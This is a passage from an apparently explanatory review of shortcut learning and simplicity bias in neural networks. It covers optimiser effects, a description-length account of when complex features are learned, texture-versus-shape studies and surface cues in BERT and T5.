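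They then trained a fully connected network on coloured digits, where colour matched the digit in 99 per cent of the training images. Colour accounted for the strongest directions of variation in these images, and digit shape for weaker ones. Networks trained with Muon, sign descent with momentum and a normalised form of gradient descent all learned to classify images with the usual colour almost perfectly. On images with the opposite colour, Muon improved much sooner than the others, but the gap was largest early in training.

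On MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit predicted the label 95 per cent of the time and the photograph always did, Muon had better worst-group accuracy than SGD throughout training. Adam began behind Muon and ended close to it. When the researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks, Muon again beat SGD on CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the network judges how one sentence relates to another, and negation words are the shortcut. Adam roughly equalled Muon on CelebA and beat it on MultiNLI. Learning modes equally therefore can't be the only reason an optimiser does better than SGD.

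*The Rich and the Simple* gives a reason why Adam might help. In the data of Shah and colleagues, the slab's first gradient was about a seventeenth of the linear coordinate's. A sign update ignores that ratio. Vasudeva and colleagues prove what follows for their Gaussian clusters, where the second coordinate acts as a blurred slab:

- Hidden units with a positive output weight grow equally fast along both coordinates and end up pointing along $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$.
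- For units with a negative output weight, the update along the second coordinate changes sign at every step and cancels out, so they point along $(-1,0)$.
- The result is the bent boundary $3x_1+|x_2|=0$.

Under gradient descent, every unit turns towards $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, and the boundary is the straight line $x_1=0$. The proof uses a linear loss, whose gradient stays the same size as predictions improve, so gradient starvation can't explain the straight boundary in this case.

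With cross-entropy and a finite sample, Adam was 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent on this task. The difference was 0.60 points when the clusters were less separated, and 0.20 points when the researchers then raised the number of dimensions from 2 to 20 and halved the network's width.

The gains were larger when the simple feature was misleading at test time. Vasudeva and colleagues put a red patch in the corner of images of the digit 0 and a green patch on images of 1 and 2. After they swapped the colours in the test images, a two-layer network trained with Adam classified 86 per cent of them correctly, compared with 66.6 per cent for SGD. The Adam network agreed with a linear classifier on 84 per cent of test images and the SGD network on 95.5 per cent.

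On MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit again predicted the label correctly 95 per cent of the time, Adam improved both the network's own predictions and what one could decode from its hidden layers. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Network's own output, digit replaced by black | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| New last layer, fitted on balanced images | 71.0 | 84.7 |

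Adam helped, but its network still got most images in the worst group wrong. The digit remained the dominant feature under both optimisers.

Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on Boolean inputs. The core feature depended on eight bits, and the spurious feature was a single bit that had a 0.9 correlation with the label. The network reached 97.9 per cent test accuracy with Adam and 89.6 per cent with SGD. After they refitted the last layer, the correlation with the core feature was 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD.

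Adam made no difference in the original slab experiments. Besides the differences already noted, those datasets were rotated at random, so the slabs didn't lie along individual inputs, whereas each feature in the Gaussian data has its own input coordinate. Since Adam evens out updates weight by weight, the rotation may have removed its advantage, as it does for the sign update in the matrix example. None of these studies tested that explanation by rotating the Gaussian data.

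### When SGD relies less on the shortcut

In the digit and pixel task of Dragutinović and colleagues, the pixel is the spurious feature and the weak mode, so SGD learned it later than the digit. Muon learned both together.

When the two features indicated different labels at the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Extending training from 10 to 100 epochs did not change the SGD network's preference, so it was not just slower to favour the pixel. Linear probes on the last hidden layer recovered both features perfectly with either optimiser, so the choice of optimiser affected how strongly the output used each feature, not whether the feature was present in that layer.

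SGD lost this advantage over Muon when the pixel was bright enough, even if only 95 or 90 per cent of the training images contained it. Adam could also do worse than SGD when the pixel was dim enough. The comparison across brightness levels uses each network's peak accuracy during training, measured on images without the pixel or with the wrong one. Someone who didn't know about the shortcut would have no such images, so they couldn't choose to stop training at that peak.

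Learning everything at once can also stop a network from finding a rule that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a routing task with seven input domains and seven output domains. The same rule always maps the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors, but each input domain encodes the numbers differently. Every domain has its own linear encoder or decoder, and all data pass through one shared hidden layer. The network trains on only 14 of the 49 input-output domain pairings.

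Both optimisers fitted the 14 pairings perfectly, but only SGD gave the right answers on the other 35. The SGD network's hidden layer had an effective rank of about 4, which is all the shared rule requires. The effective rank was much higher in the network trained with spectral gradient descent.

A likely reason is that a shared representation receives gradient from every pairing that uses it. Under gradient descent, it therefore grows faster than one used by a single pairing, and it fits the data before the separate solutions have developed. Orthogonalisation removes this advantage by making the growth rates equal. Here the preference for the simple solution is useful, and it comes from the optimiser, since the network memorises the pairings separately under spectral gradient descent.

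The researchers found something similar in a two-layer transformer that continued sequences of numbers around a cycle of eight. The training sequences had steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, the model also learned to continue sequences with a step of −2, but it did not with Muon, Adam or AdamW (Adam with a separate form of weight decay).

This is weak evidence about the transformers used in practice. SGD lost its advantage when the researchers added layer normalisation or fully connected layers, or replaced squared error with cross-entropy, all of which are standard in language models. It also struggled when they reduced the rank of the attention heads. The researchers note that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, so it may not be a real alternative at that scale.

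### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method designed to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights increase the loss only slightly. It first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights.

Chang and Khanna analyse which solutions this method can stay near. Around a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, full-batch gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies a small deviation by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so it is stable only if $\eta\lambda<2$. With SAM, the condition becomes

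$$\eta\left(\lambda+\frac{\rho}{\alpha}\lambda^2\right)<2,$$

where the constant $\alpha$ stands in for the length of the gradient, which in reality changes during training. For $\eta=0.1$, gradient descent tolerates curvature up to 20. With $\rho/\alpha=0.05$, SAM tolerates only about 12.4.

With small batches, stability also depends on how much the training examples share directions of curvature. Suppose that each of 100 examples curves the loss equally and in only one direction. Chang and Khanna's coherence measure is 1 if all the directions are different, as when each example has its own hidden unit, and 100 if they all coincide. Their bound guarantees that SGD will leave a minimum if the curvature exceeds a threshold proportional to this measure. SAM lowers the threshold, and they conclude that it strengthens SGD's simplicity bias.

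"Simple" here only means sharing features instead of memorising examples. A rule based on the digit and a rule based on the photograph both do that, so the theory gives no clear reason to expect SAM to favour the digit.

Experiments on competing features suggest the opposite. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) reports that SAM suppresses features the network has already learned well, which lets it learn the remaining ones. In their experiments, SAM produced better features on datasets including Waterbirds, CelebA and a combination of CIFAR and MNIST images. The two papers are compatible if SAM discourages memorisation and also balances the features that examples share, but neither "SAM increases simplicity bias" nor "SAM reduces simplicity bias" accurately summarises both.

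### Why the studies disagree about optimisers

Most of the disagreement between the Muon studies disappears once one asks which feature is the stronger signal in the input.

| Data | Stronger signal | Optimiser that relied less on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (Vasudeva and colleagues) | Colour, the shortcut | Muon, mainly early in training |
| MNIST-CIFAR (Vasudeva and colleagues) | Digit, the shortcut | Muon and Adam |
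| Digit with a pixel of low intensity (Dragutinović and colleagues) | Digit, the core feature | SGD |
| Digit with a pixel of high intensity (Dragutinović and colleagues) | Pixel, the shortcut | Muon |

SGD learns the stronger signal first, which helps if that signal is the core feature and hurts if it is the shortcut. Muon gives the weaker signal a more equal start, which helps on some data and hurts on other data. The last two rows are the best evidence for this account because they differ only in the pixel's brightness. The rule for using the pixel is equally simple at either brightness, so these experiments test the effect of signal strength more than complexity.

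The studies also measure different things. A lead early in training may disappear by the end, as it does in the linear theory of Muon. A network can do well with a refitted last layer while the shortcut still dominates its original output, as happened with Adam on MNIST-CIFAR.

### How much each source explains

The sampling experiments are good evidence that a network's design favours simple functions before training begins. They explain why very different search methods find solutions that predict well. They are much less informative about why a network ignores a second predictive feature, because ordinary test labels can't distinguish solutions that use that feature from solutions that don't.

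Changing the optimiser can change which feature a network relies on, so the path of training matters. In the digit and pixel task, SGD and Muon had the same network, data and available solutions, but they led to different dominant features. The choice of optimiser can therefore matter much more for which features a network relies on than for its ordinary accuracy. With the coloured patches, SGD and Adam differed by nearly 20 points once the colours no longer matched the digits.

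The optimisation path doesn't explain everything. On MNIST-CIFAR, the digit dominated with both SGD and Adam, and in the slab experiments three optimisers gave the same extreme result. The optimiser can determine which feature dominates when the two are more closely matched, but when one is much easier for the network to use, the optimiser may change only how completely that feature dominates.

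## When is the complex feature learned as well?

With any optimiser, learning the complex feature does little to improve a network's predictions on the training data unless the simple feature fails to predict some of the labels. How many it fails to predict depends on the dataset. Marty and colleagues propose a formula for how many examples are needed before the complex feature is worth learning.

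### What a complex rule costs and what it saves

The formula comes from the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as a form of compression. Suppose two people have the same training images, but only one of them has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a rule for predicting labels from images, which takes $L$ bits. Each label then costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the rule gives it. Part of this cost may be unavoidable because no rule predicts the labels perfectly, but that part is the same for every rule. Without it, the total for $N$ labels is

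$$L+N D,$$

where $D$ is the average number of excess bits per label. Marty and colleagues treat a trained network as if it were a sender who picks the rule with the lowest expected total.

The simple and the complex rule cost the same when $L_{\text{simple}}+ND_{\text{simple}}=L_{\text{complex}}+ND_{\text{complex}}$. Solving for $N$ gives the switching size:

$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

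For example, suppose the simple rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.3 excess bits per label, roughly what a feature leaves when it is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose the complex rule takes 2,000 bits and leaves no excess. Then $N^*=1{,}900/0.3$, or about 6,300 examples. With 1,000 examples, the total is 400 bits for the simple rule and 2,000 for the complex one, so the simple rule is preferred. With 10,000 examples, the totals are 3,100 and 2,000, so the complex rule is preferred.

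If the simple feature always matches the label, neither rule leaves any excess bits and the denominator is zero. The complex rule then needs 1,900 more bits than the simple rule at every dataset size, so adding data never causes a switch to the complex rule. This fits the slab experiments of Shah and colleagues, in which both features predicted the label perfectly. It also fits the main theorem of *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, which shows that the linear spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

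In Du's four-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, the digit leaves exactly one bit of the label undetermined, and the network learned to get that bit from the photograph. Du measured how much the photograph influenced the choice between the two remaining classes, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 100 (each kind of photograph always led to the same answer). The network scored 93.65, compared with 0.93 when the digit determined the label completely. The formula also suggests why the network learned to tell vehicles from animals but not cars from trucks. The first distinction already supplies the missing bit, so a finer rule would raise $L$ without lowering $D$.

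### Measuring the length of a rule

Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimate $L$ by prequential coding. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender transmits the first label using the untrained network's predictions, both sides train on it, and the sender uses the updated network for the next label. In this scheme nobody ever sends the rule itself. Its cost shows up as the extra bits that the sender pays while the network is still learning:

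$$L\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\text{loss on label } i \text{ after training on the first } i-1\;-\;\text{final loss}\right).$$

If a network uses 1 bit for each of the first 500 labels, 0.4 bits for each of the next 1,000 and none after that, its rule is $500+400=900$ bits long. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so the researchers retrained only at exponentially growing dataset sizes.

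The formula was tested on a small network that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The images came from two groups, called environments, with opposite colour codes. Low digits were green and high digits red in one environment, and the reverse in the other. In the first scenario, 75 per cent of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time, while shape always did. A colour rule then leaves 0.81 excess bits per label. As the training set grew, the network shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape, as the formula predicts.

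To predict the switching size, the researchers measured each feature's cost on data with all the other features shuffled. They took the observed switch to be the size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across many settings of noise and complexity, the predicted and observed sizes were close, with a correlation of 0.976. This agreement is informative because a feature's cost when learned alone need not predict whether the network relies on it when other features are available. But the correlation pools two scenarios, and a large difference between their typical switching sizes would raise it by itself.

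The network also switched gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues compare only rules that use separate sets of features, but a real network can use some features from both sets. Their experiment also doesn't fully separate the amount of data from the amount of training. They used batches of 64 and trained until the loss stopped improving, so each pass through a larger dataset contained more updates.

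### When more data makes a network less robust

The complex feature can be the one that fails in new settings. In the second scenario, the digit's shape predicted the label only 85 per cent of the time. Colour alone was useless because the two environments were equally common. Each image also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn from 50 random patterns specific to its environment. The watermark showed which colour code applied, so a network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine watermark and colour to predict every label.

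The network relied on the digit's shape when it had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermark and colour when it had more. The watermark rule would fail on images with new patterns or a new colour code. The shape rule needs 0.61 more bits per label than the watermark rule, so if the watermark rule took 5,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the switch would come at about 8,200 examples. With fewer examples, the network's preference for simple rules would keep it from using the more complicated shortcut.

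A larger bank of patterns lengthens the watermark rule and should therefore delay the switch. Marty and colleagues state this in their text, but in the caption of their results plot they write that a more complex feature causes an earlier switch. The caption must be a mistake, because a larger $L_{\text{complex}}$ increases the numerator of the formula.

### Exceptions that the network memorises

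The noisy linear dataset of Shah and colleagues is a harder test of the formula. Networks trained on it memorised the exceptions and never learned a slab rule that worked on new examples. The noisy coordinate carries no information about the labels of about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples. A rule based on it needs one bit for each of these labels and almost none for the rest, so $D_{\text{simple}}$ is 0.1 and the total excess is 4,000 bits. The formula predicts a switch only if the slab rule is less than 4,000 bits longer than the linear one. If it were 20,000 bits longer, the switch would come at 200,000 examples. Nobody has measured the slab rule's length, so the result neither supports nor refutes the formula.

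Memorisation does not change the length of the sender's message, since storing a random label takes one bit and so does transmitting it. But it greatly affects gradient descent, because a memorised example has almost no residual left to push the network towards the slabs. The formula identifies the rule that gives the shortest message, but training still has to find that rule. Repeating the experiment with several hundred thousand examples would help to show whether the slab rule took too many bits to describe or training failed to find it.

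### How a stronger correlation slows the complex feature

Qiu and colleagues ruled out memorisation in their main experiments by drawing new examples at every step. Their core feature always predicts the label, and a simpler spurious feature agrees with it on a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The two features are either both parities or both staircase functions, whose terms each add one new input. They counted how many epochs a network with 100 hidden units needed before its predictions on balanced data reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature.

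Simpler spurious features slowed the learning of the core feature more, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The correlation had little effect until $\lambda$ reached about 0.8, after which the training time rose steeply.

A short calculation accounts for much of this pattern. Suppose the network has fully learned the spurious feature and has not yet learned the core one. Its best strategy is to give the label that the spurious feature indicates a probability of $\lambda$. The residual is then $1-\lambda$ on examples where the features agree and $\lambda$ on examples where they disagree. Weighted by how common these examples are, the residuals that drive the core feature add up to

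$$\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\lambda=2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

With no correlation, $\lambda$ and the sum are both ½. The spurious feature therefore multiplies the core feature's gradient by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.64 at $\lambda=0.8$ and 0.04 at $\lambda=0.99$. This factor doesn't depend on how simple the spurious feature is, but the network learns a simpler feature sooner, so the core feature's gradient shrinks earlier.

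The table compares this factor with the switching size for a complex rule that is always right and 1,900 bits longer than the shortcut.

| Shortcut is right (per cent) | Core feature's gradient, relative to no correlation | Switching size | Exceptions in a dataset of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.75 | 2,300 | 590 |
| 95 | 0.19 | 6,600 | 330 |
| 99 | 0.04 | 23,500 | 235 |
| 99.9 | 0.004 | 167,000 | 167 |
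| 100 | 0 | No switch | None |

The gradient factor concerns how fast the network learns and the switching size concerns which rule it prefers, but the last few exceptions matter most in both columns. The table also simplifies by holding the shortcut's length fixed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose, so a strong correlation can make the shortcut easier to learn as well as more useful.

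Learning the core feature doesn't make a network drop the spurious one. Suppose the core feature adds $\gamma_c$ to the logit of the correct class, and the spurious feature adds $\gamma_s$ when it agrees and subtracts it when it doesn't. At $\lambda=0.9$, the loss is lowest at $\gamma_s=2.20$ when $\gamma_c$ is 0, and still at $\gamma_s=1.17$ when $\gamma_c$ is 3. Qiu and colleagues write that the optimal $\gamma_s$ tends to zero as $\gamma_c$ grows, but their loss formula gives a limit of $\frac12\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, or 1.10. A network can therefore classify every example by the core feature and still be less confident when the spurious feature disagrees. In their experiments, the spurious feature stayed readable in the hidden layer at high $\lambda$ and faded only when $\lambda$ was low, around 0.6.

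### Which feature gets ahead at the start

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) analyse the kernel regime and give a condition that combines correlation with the strength of each feature. The core feature has strength $\beta_c$ and always matches the label. The spurious feature has strength $\beta_s$ and matches the label on a fraction $\alpha$ of examples.

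At the start, every example has an average residual of ½, so the core feature's contribution to the logit grows at the rate $\beta_c/2$. For the spurious feature, the mismatched examples pull the other way and cancel some of the matched ones. What remains is a share $\alpha-(1-\alpha)=2\alpha-1$. The spurious feature therefore gets ahead if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

If $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta_c=1$ and $\beta_s=2$, then $(2\alpha-1)\beta_s=1.2$, which is greater than $\beta_c$, so the shortcut grows faster. The scores of mismatched examples then move in the wrong direction at first, and their loss rises. If $\beta_s=1.2$ instead, the product is 0.72, so the core feature grows faster and the loss falls on every example. A shortcut that is no stronger than the core feature can't grow faster than it at any correlation. The first gradients that Qiu and colleagues derive for parities contain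 the same factor, written $2\lambda-1$, with strengths that shrink rapidly as the number of bits grows.

Fazla and Hashemi also report that a simulated linear model follows their condition, but in that model $\beta$ multiplies the input. A feature's size therefore counts twice, once in the gradient of its weight and again when that weight multiplies the input. Which feature's contribution grows faster at first then depends on whether $\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1)$ exceeds $\beta_c^2$. This squared condition agrees with the original in the two cases above but not at $\beta_s=1.5$, where its left side is 1.35 and the original's is 0.9.

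In either form, the condition covers only the beginning of training. A linear model that starts with the shortcut will still learn to rely on the core feature if it trains for long enough and can't use noise to memorise the exceptions. The model of Puli and colleagues did memorise them this way. The condition also treats all examples as equally clear. Fazla and Hashemi give a more general version in which each example has its own feature strengths. The model's prediction for a mismatched photograph with an unusually distinct bird can then improve from the first step, while its predictions for others get worse.

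### Counterexamples and minority groups

Examples on which the shortcut fails make up the minority groups of a dataset. The rarer they are, the more bits a shortcut rule needs to encode each one. If the rule gives the label it predicts a probability of 0.95, an exception takes 4.3 bits, and at 0.999 it takes 10. This is why the number of exceptions needed for a switch falls from 590 to 167 in the table, even though the dataset has to grow about seventyfold to contain them.

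Discarding ordinary examples also raises the share of exceptions. Fazla and Hashemi train one network to pick up the shortcut and another to learn what the first misses. They use both networks' losses to choose a subset of images that represents all groups, without knowing which group each image belongs to. Ordinary training on the 10 per cent of Waterbirds they selected, about 480 images, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33 per cent.

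On 480 balanced images, the background saves no bits, so the description-length account favours a bird rule if it takes fewer than 480 bits to describe. This holds even though the balanced set gives less reason to learn a complex bird rule than the full 4,795 images, where a background rule is right 95 per cent of the time but leaves about 1,370 excess bits. The bird rule may well take fewer than 480 bits for a network that has already learned about birds elsewhere, but probably not for an untrained one. That would explain why Kirichenko and colleagues had so little success when they retrained every layer from scratch on a small balanced set.

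Noise in the core feature partly offsets the effect of the shortcut's exceptions, so more data is needed before the network switches to the core feature. If the shortcut is right 95 per cent of the time and the core feature's accuracy drops from 100 to 97 per cent, the switching size for 1,900 extra bits rises from 6,600 examples to about 20,700. Li and colleagues likewise report that randomness in the data can keep a shortcut dominant.

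### Longer training and larger networks

Extra training helps when the exceptions continue to produce a gradient. On coloured digits, Li and colleagues found that a network learned colour quickly at first and that the digit itself became dominant only later. They also reduced reliance on the shortcut by using smaller batches, which make updates noisier. In Qiu and colleagues' setting, the gradient factor is 0.04 at 99 per cent agreement, so the core feature initially takes about 25 times as long to make the same progress. Their networks eventually learned the core feature because new exceptions kept arriving.

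Longer training helps much less when the simple feature predicts the label perfectly. In the worked example of gradient starvation, the second feature's share of the logit fell slightly as training continued. On a fixed training set, memorisation can also cut short the learning of the complex feature. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 examples of a parity task, and many runs settled at a low correlation with the core feature. The outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

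There is less evidence about network size, and it is mixed. Qiu and colleagues suggest, based on their theory, that a small network may never learn the core feature because units that have specialised in the spurious feature stop receiving any gradient for the core one. They didn't test this, but they did try deeper networks, which behaved like the shallow one. In an earlier paper that they cite, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa and colleagues instead argue that having too many weights makes the problem worse.

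Both effects are plausible, since a larger network has more room for the complex rule and also more room to memorise exceptions. In the noisy dataset of Shah and colleagues, a seven-slab rule needs only six cuts, while memorising the exceptions takes many more, so a small enough network should store the slab rule more easily. Yet even their networks with 100 to 300 units per layer fitted at least two thirds of the exceptions that the noisy coordinate gets wrong. When the simple feature predicts every label, size seems to make no difference. Networks with 2,000 hidden units ignored the slabs, as does the infinitely wide network in the theorem of Morwani and colleagues.

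### Pretraining

Pretraining can reduce the number of bits a network needs to learn the complex rule in a new task. Marty and colleagues suggest that this may explain the benefits of pretraining, but they don't test it. In the example with rules of 100 and 2,000 bits, suppose pretraining has already supplied all but 200 bits of the complex rule. The switching size then drops from 6,300 to about 330. Pretraining may also reduce the bits needed for the shortcut, so the benefit depends on which rule is shortened more.

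Experiments by Qiu and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained a ResNet-50 on images of cars and trucks, each stacked with a simpler image that matched the label 95 per cent of the time. The simpler images came from one of three pairs of classes, which were 0 and 1, 7 and 9, or dress and coat. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to the choice of simple image than networks with random starting weights. The pretrained networks also withstood stronger correlations and relied less on the spurious feature throughout training. On Waterbirds, networks with random starting weights failed to learn the birds at all, which agrees with the results of Kirichenko and colleagues.

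Pretraining can preserve the complex feature even when the network doesn't need it to fit the new data. Kirichenko and colleagues removed every image from Waterbirds in which the bird and background didn't match, which makes the denominator of the formula zero. After training on the remaining images, their pretrained network could still recognise birds on plain grey backgrounds.

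## Does the same thing happen with natural images and language models?

In the laboratory experiments, researchers chose the features and knew how often each one matched the label. A photograph of a cat, by contrast, contains an outline, ears, fur, a colour and perhaps a sofa, each of which helps to predict the label but seldom does so perfectly. A single simple feature therefore rarely removes all the residuals, whereas the linear coordinate did when networks ignored the slabs. Networks trained on natural images and text still prefer some features, but they usually don't ignore the others completely.

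### Texture and shape in photographs

The best-known bias in image networks is towards texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and convolutional networks (CNNs) on images whose shape and texture came from different classes. They made the images by style transfer, which redraws one picture in the surface pattern of another. People classified them mostly by shape. For an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4 per cent and "black swan" 9.6 per cent, which left almost nothing for any kind of cat.

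The same architecture learned to rely on shape when it was trained on a version of ImageNet redrawn with style transfer. The preference for texture therefore depended on the training images as well as the architecture. Texture nevertheless became a standard example of a shortcut, and Li and colleagues still cited it as one in 2026.

This experiment did not measure whether texture or shape is simpler for a network. The preference for texture looked like simplicity bias because a small patch of fur is enough to recognise a texture, while an outline requires the network to combine distant parts of the image. In Hermann and Lampinen's controlled images, however, shape was easier than texture to read from the networks, both before and after training.

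Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of the conflict-image experiment. The texture cue also carried colour and pieces of contour, so a network that followed it wasn't necessarily using texture. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape cue. The people in the study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

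The objection about the background fits what is known about availability. Hermann and colleagues cite one study in which networks classified by shape more often as the researchers faded the background texture, and another in which networks preferred whichever object covered more pixels. The result of a conflict test can therefore depend partly on how strongly the experimenter presented each cue.

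Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and suppressed shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3×3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up what they call local shape, meaning parts such as ears and wheels. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

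| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

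The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy without local shape. The results of CLIP, which was trained on images with text, were closest to people's. The vision transformer and ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN, had very similar results, so the outcome did not depend on whether the model was a CNN or a transformer.

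### What the two tests can show

The conflict test resembles a swap, and the suppression test is closer to a shuffle. The two tests' results can both be right. Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, texture adds 5 to the logit for "cat" and shape adds 4. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" gets 5 and "cat" gets only 4, so the network answers "elephant". If a filter removes the texture, "cat" still leads by 4. This network would follow texture in every conflict but lose no accuracy when texture is removed.

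A conflict test can thus show which cue the network follows when two disagree, but not whether it needs that cue in ordinary photographs. A suppression test can show whether accuracy depends on a cue, but it can miss a cue the network uses if another cue can replace it. This limitation matters for Burgert and colleagues' results because they mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and such photographs may well contain several cues that are each enough to classify them.

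The manipulations also suppressed shape much more than texture. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, at nearly the same filter setting, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture signal and 80 per cent of the shape signal. Shuffling a 6×6 grid left all of the texture signal but only 18 per cent of the shape signal. The earlier comparison between 80 and 28 per cent therefore compares the effect of losing about half the texture signal with that of losing about four-fifths of the shape signal. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves confuse a network. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the incomplete removal and these artefacts.

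The basic ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, so it could often classify images without their overall outline. That agrees with the older view that CNNs classify by local patterns. Part of the dispute is over whether to call those patterns texture or local shape, and the conflict images contained both.

Neither test supports a fixed ranking from simple to complex features. When Burgert and colleagues removed two cues and left only one, networks did best with shape, worse with texture, and could do almost nothing with colour. Yet colour was the dominant cue in Scimeca and colleagues' images, where every cue predicted the label perfectly. Colour is easy for a network to use, but in ImageNet it doesn't predict enough of the labels, so the network has to learn other cues.

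The preferences also changed with the subject of the images when Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on medical and satellite images. The networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, except on chest images without colour, and those trained on satellite images depended more on texture. Fields and residential areas differ in texture, so using texture to tell them apart is not necessarily a shortcut.

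### A surface cue or a grammatical one

Language models can also rely on the words in a sentence and ignore its structure. BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in missing words, classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In the task's training data, 90 per cent of the sentence pairs with such overlap were labelled "implies". BERT relied on this overlap even though it also represented who did what to whom, which probes could recover with over 90 per cent accuracy.

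In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two quantities decide the outcome: how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining, and how many training examples show that the surface cue can be wrong. They measured extractability by prequential coding, which Marty and colleagues later used to measure the length of a rule. Here a feature's description length is the total number of bits a classifier needs to encode the labels while it learns to detect the feature.

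The first experiment used a small LSTM and sequences of ten numbers. The surface cue was whether the number 2 appeared, which had a description length of about 370 bits. When the true feature was whether the number 1 appeared, which is equally easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the surface cue once 0.1 per cent of the training examples contradicted it. When the true feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network still failed even when a large share of the training examples contradicted the cue.

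That last case is weaker evidence about competition than it seems. The description length of the first-and-last rule was nearly 398,000 bits, although sending all 200,000 labels with no rule takes only 200,000 bits. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting on small amounts of data. The network may therefore have had trouble learning the rule whether or not a surface cue was present.

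The experiments with English sentences avoid this problem for the larger models, because BERT and T5, a model that converts one text into another, could learn every grammatical feature in isolation. The task was to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For example, "ever" is acceptable in "No student who was wrong ever resigned", but not in "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". The true feature is whether the negation governs "ever", and the surface cue is whether the sentence contains a negation word.

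Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairs of features and started with 2,000 training sentences per pair. They then raised the share of counterexamples until the model classified almost perfectly. The easier the grammatical feature was to extract relative to the surface cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5). When the grammatical feature was easier to extract, models used it even without counterexamples in the training data.

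The description-length formula predicts this pattern. Suppose a dataset has 900 grammatical sentences, all containing the surface cue, and 1,100 ungrammatical ones, 200 of which also contain it. The surface rule then leaves about 750 bits unexplained, so a grammatical rule is worth learning if it is less than 750 bits longer. With only two counterexamples instead of 200, that limit falls to about 21 bits. If the grammatical rule is shorter than the surface rule, the formula favors it even without counterexamples.

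As Lovering and colleagues point out, the experiments do not show that extractability causes the preference, because they compared existing features instead of making one feature easier to extract. A third factor, such as a feature's frequency in the pretraining text, could make it both easy to extract and widely used.

Pretraining can teach a model to prefer grammatical features as well as to represent them, but the preference may take a lot of text to develop. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained models on sentences that supported a surface rule and a grammatical rule equally well. It found that models could extract grammatical features without preferring to use them. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, did eventually acquire a preference for linguistic generalisations, but the paper concludes that models need abundant data to do so.

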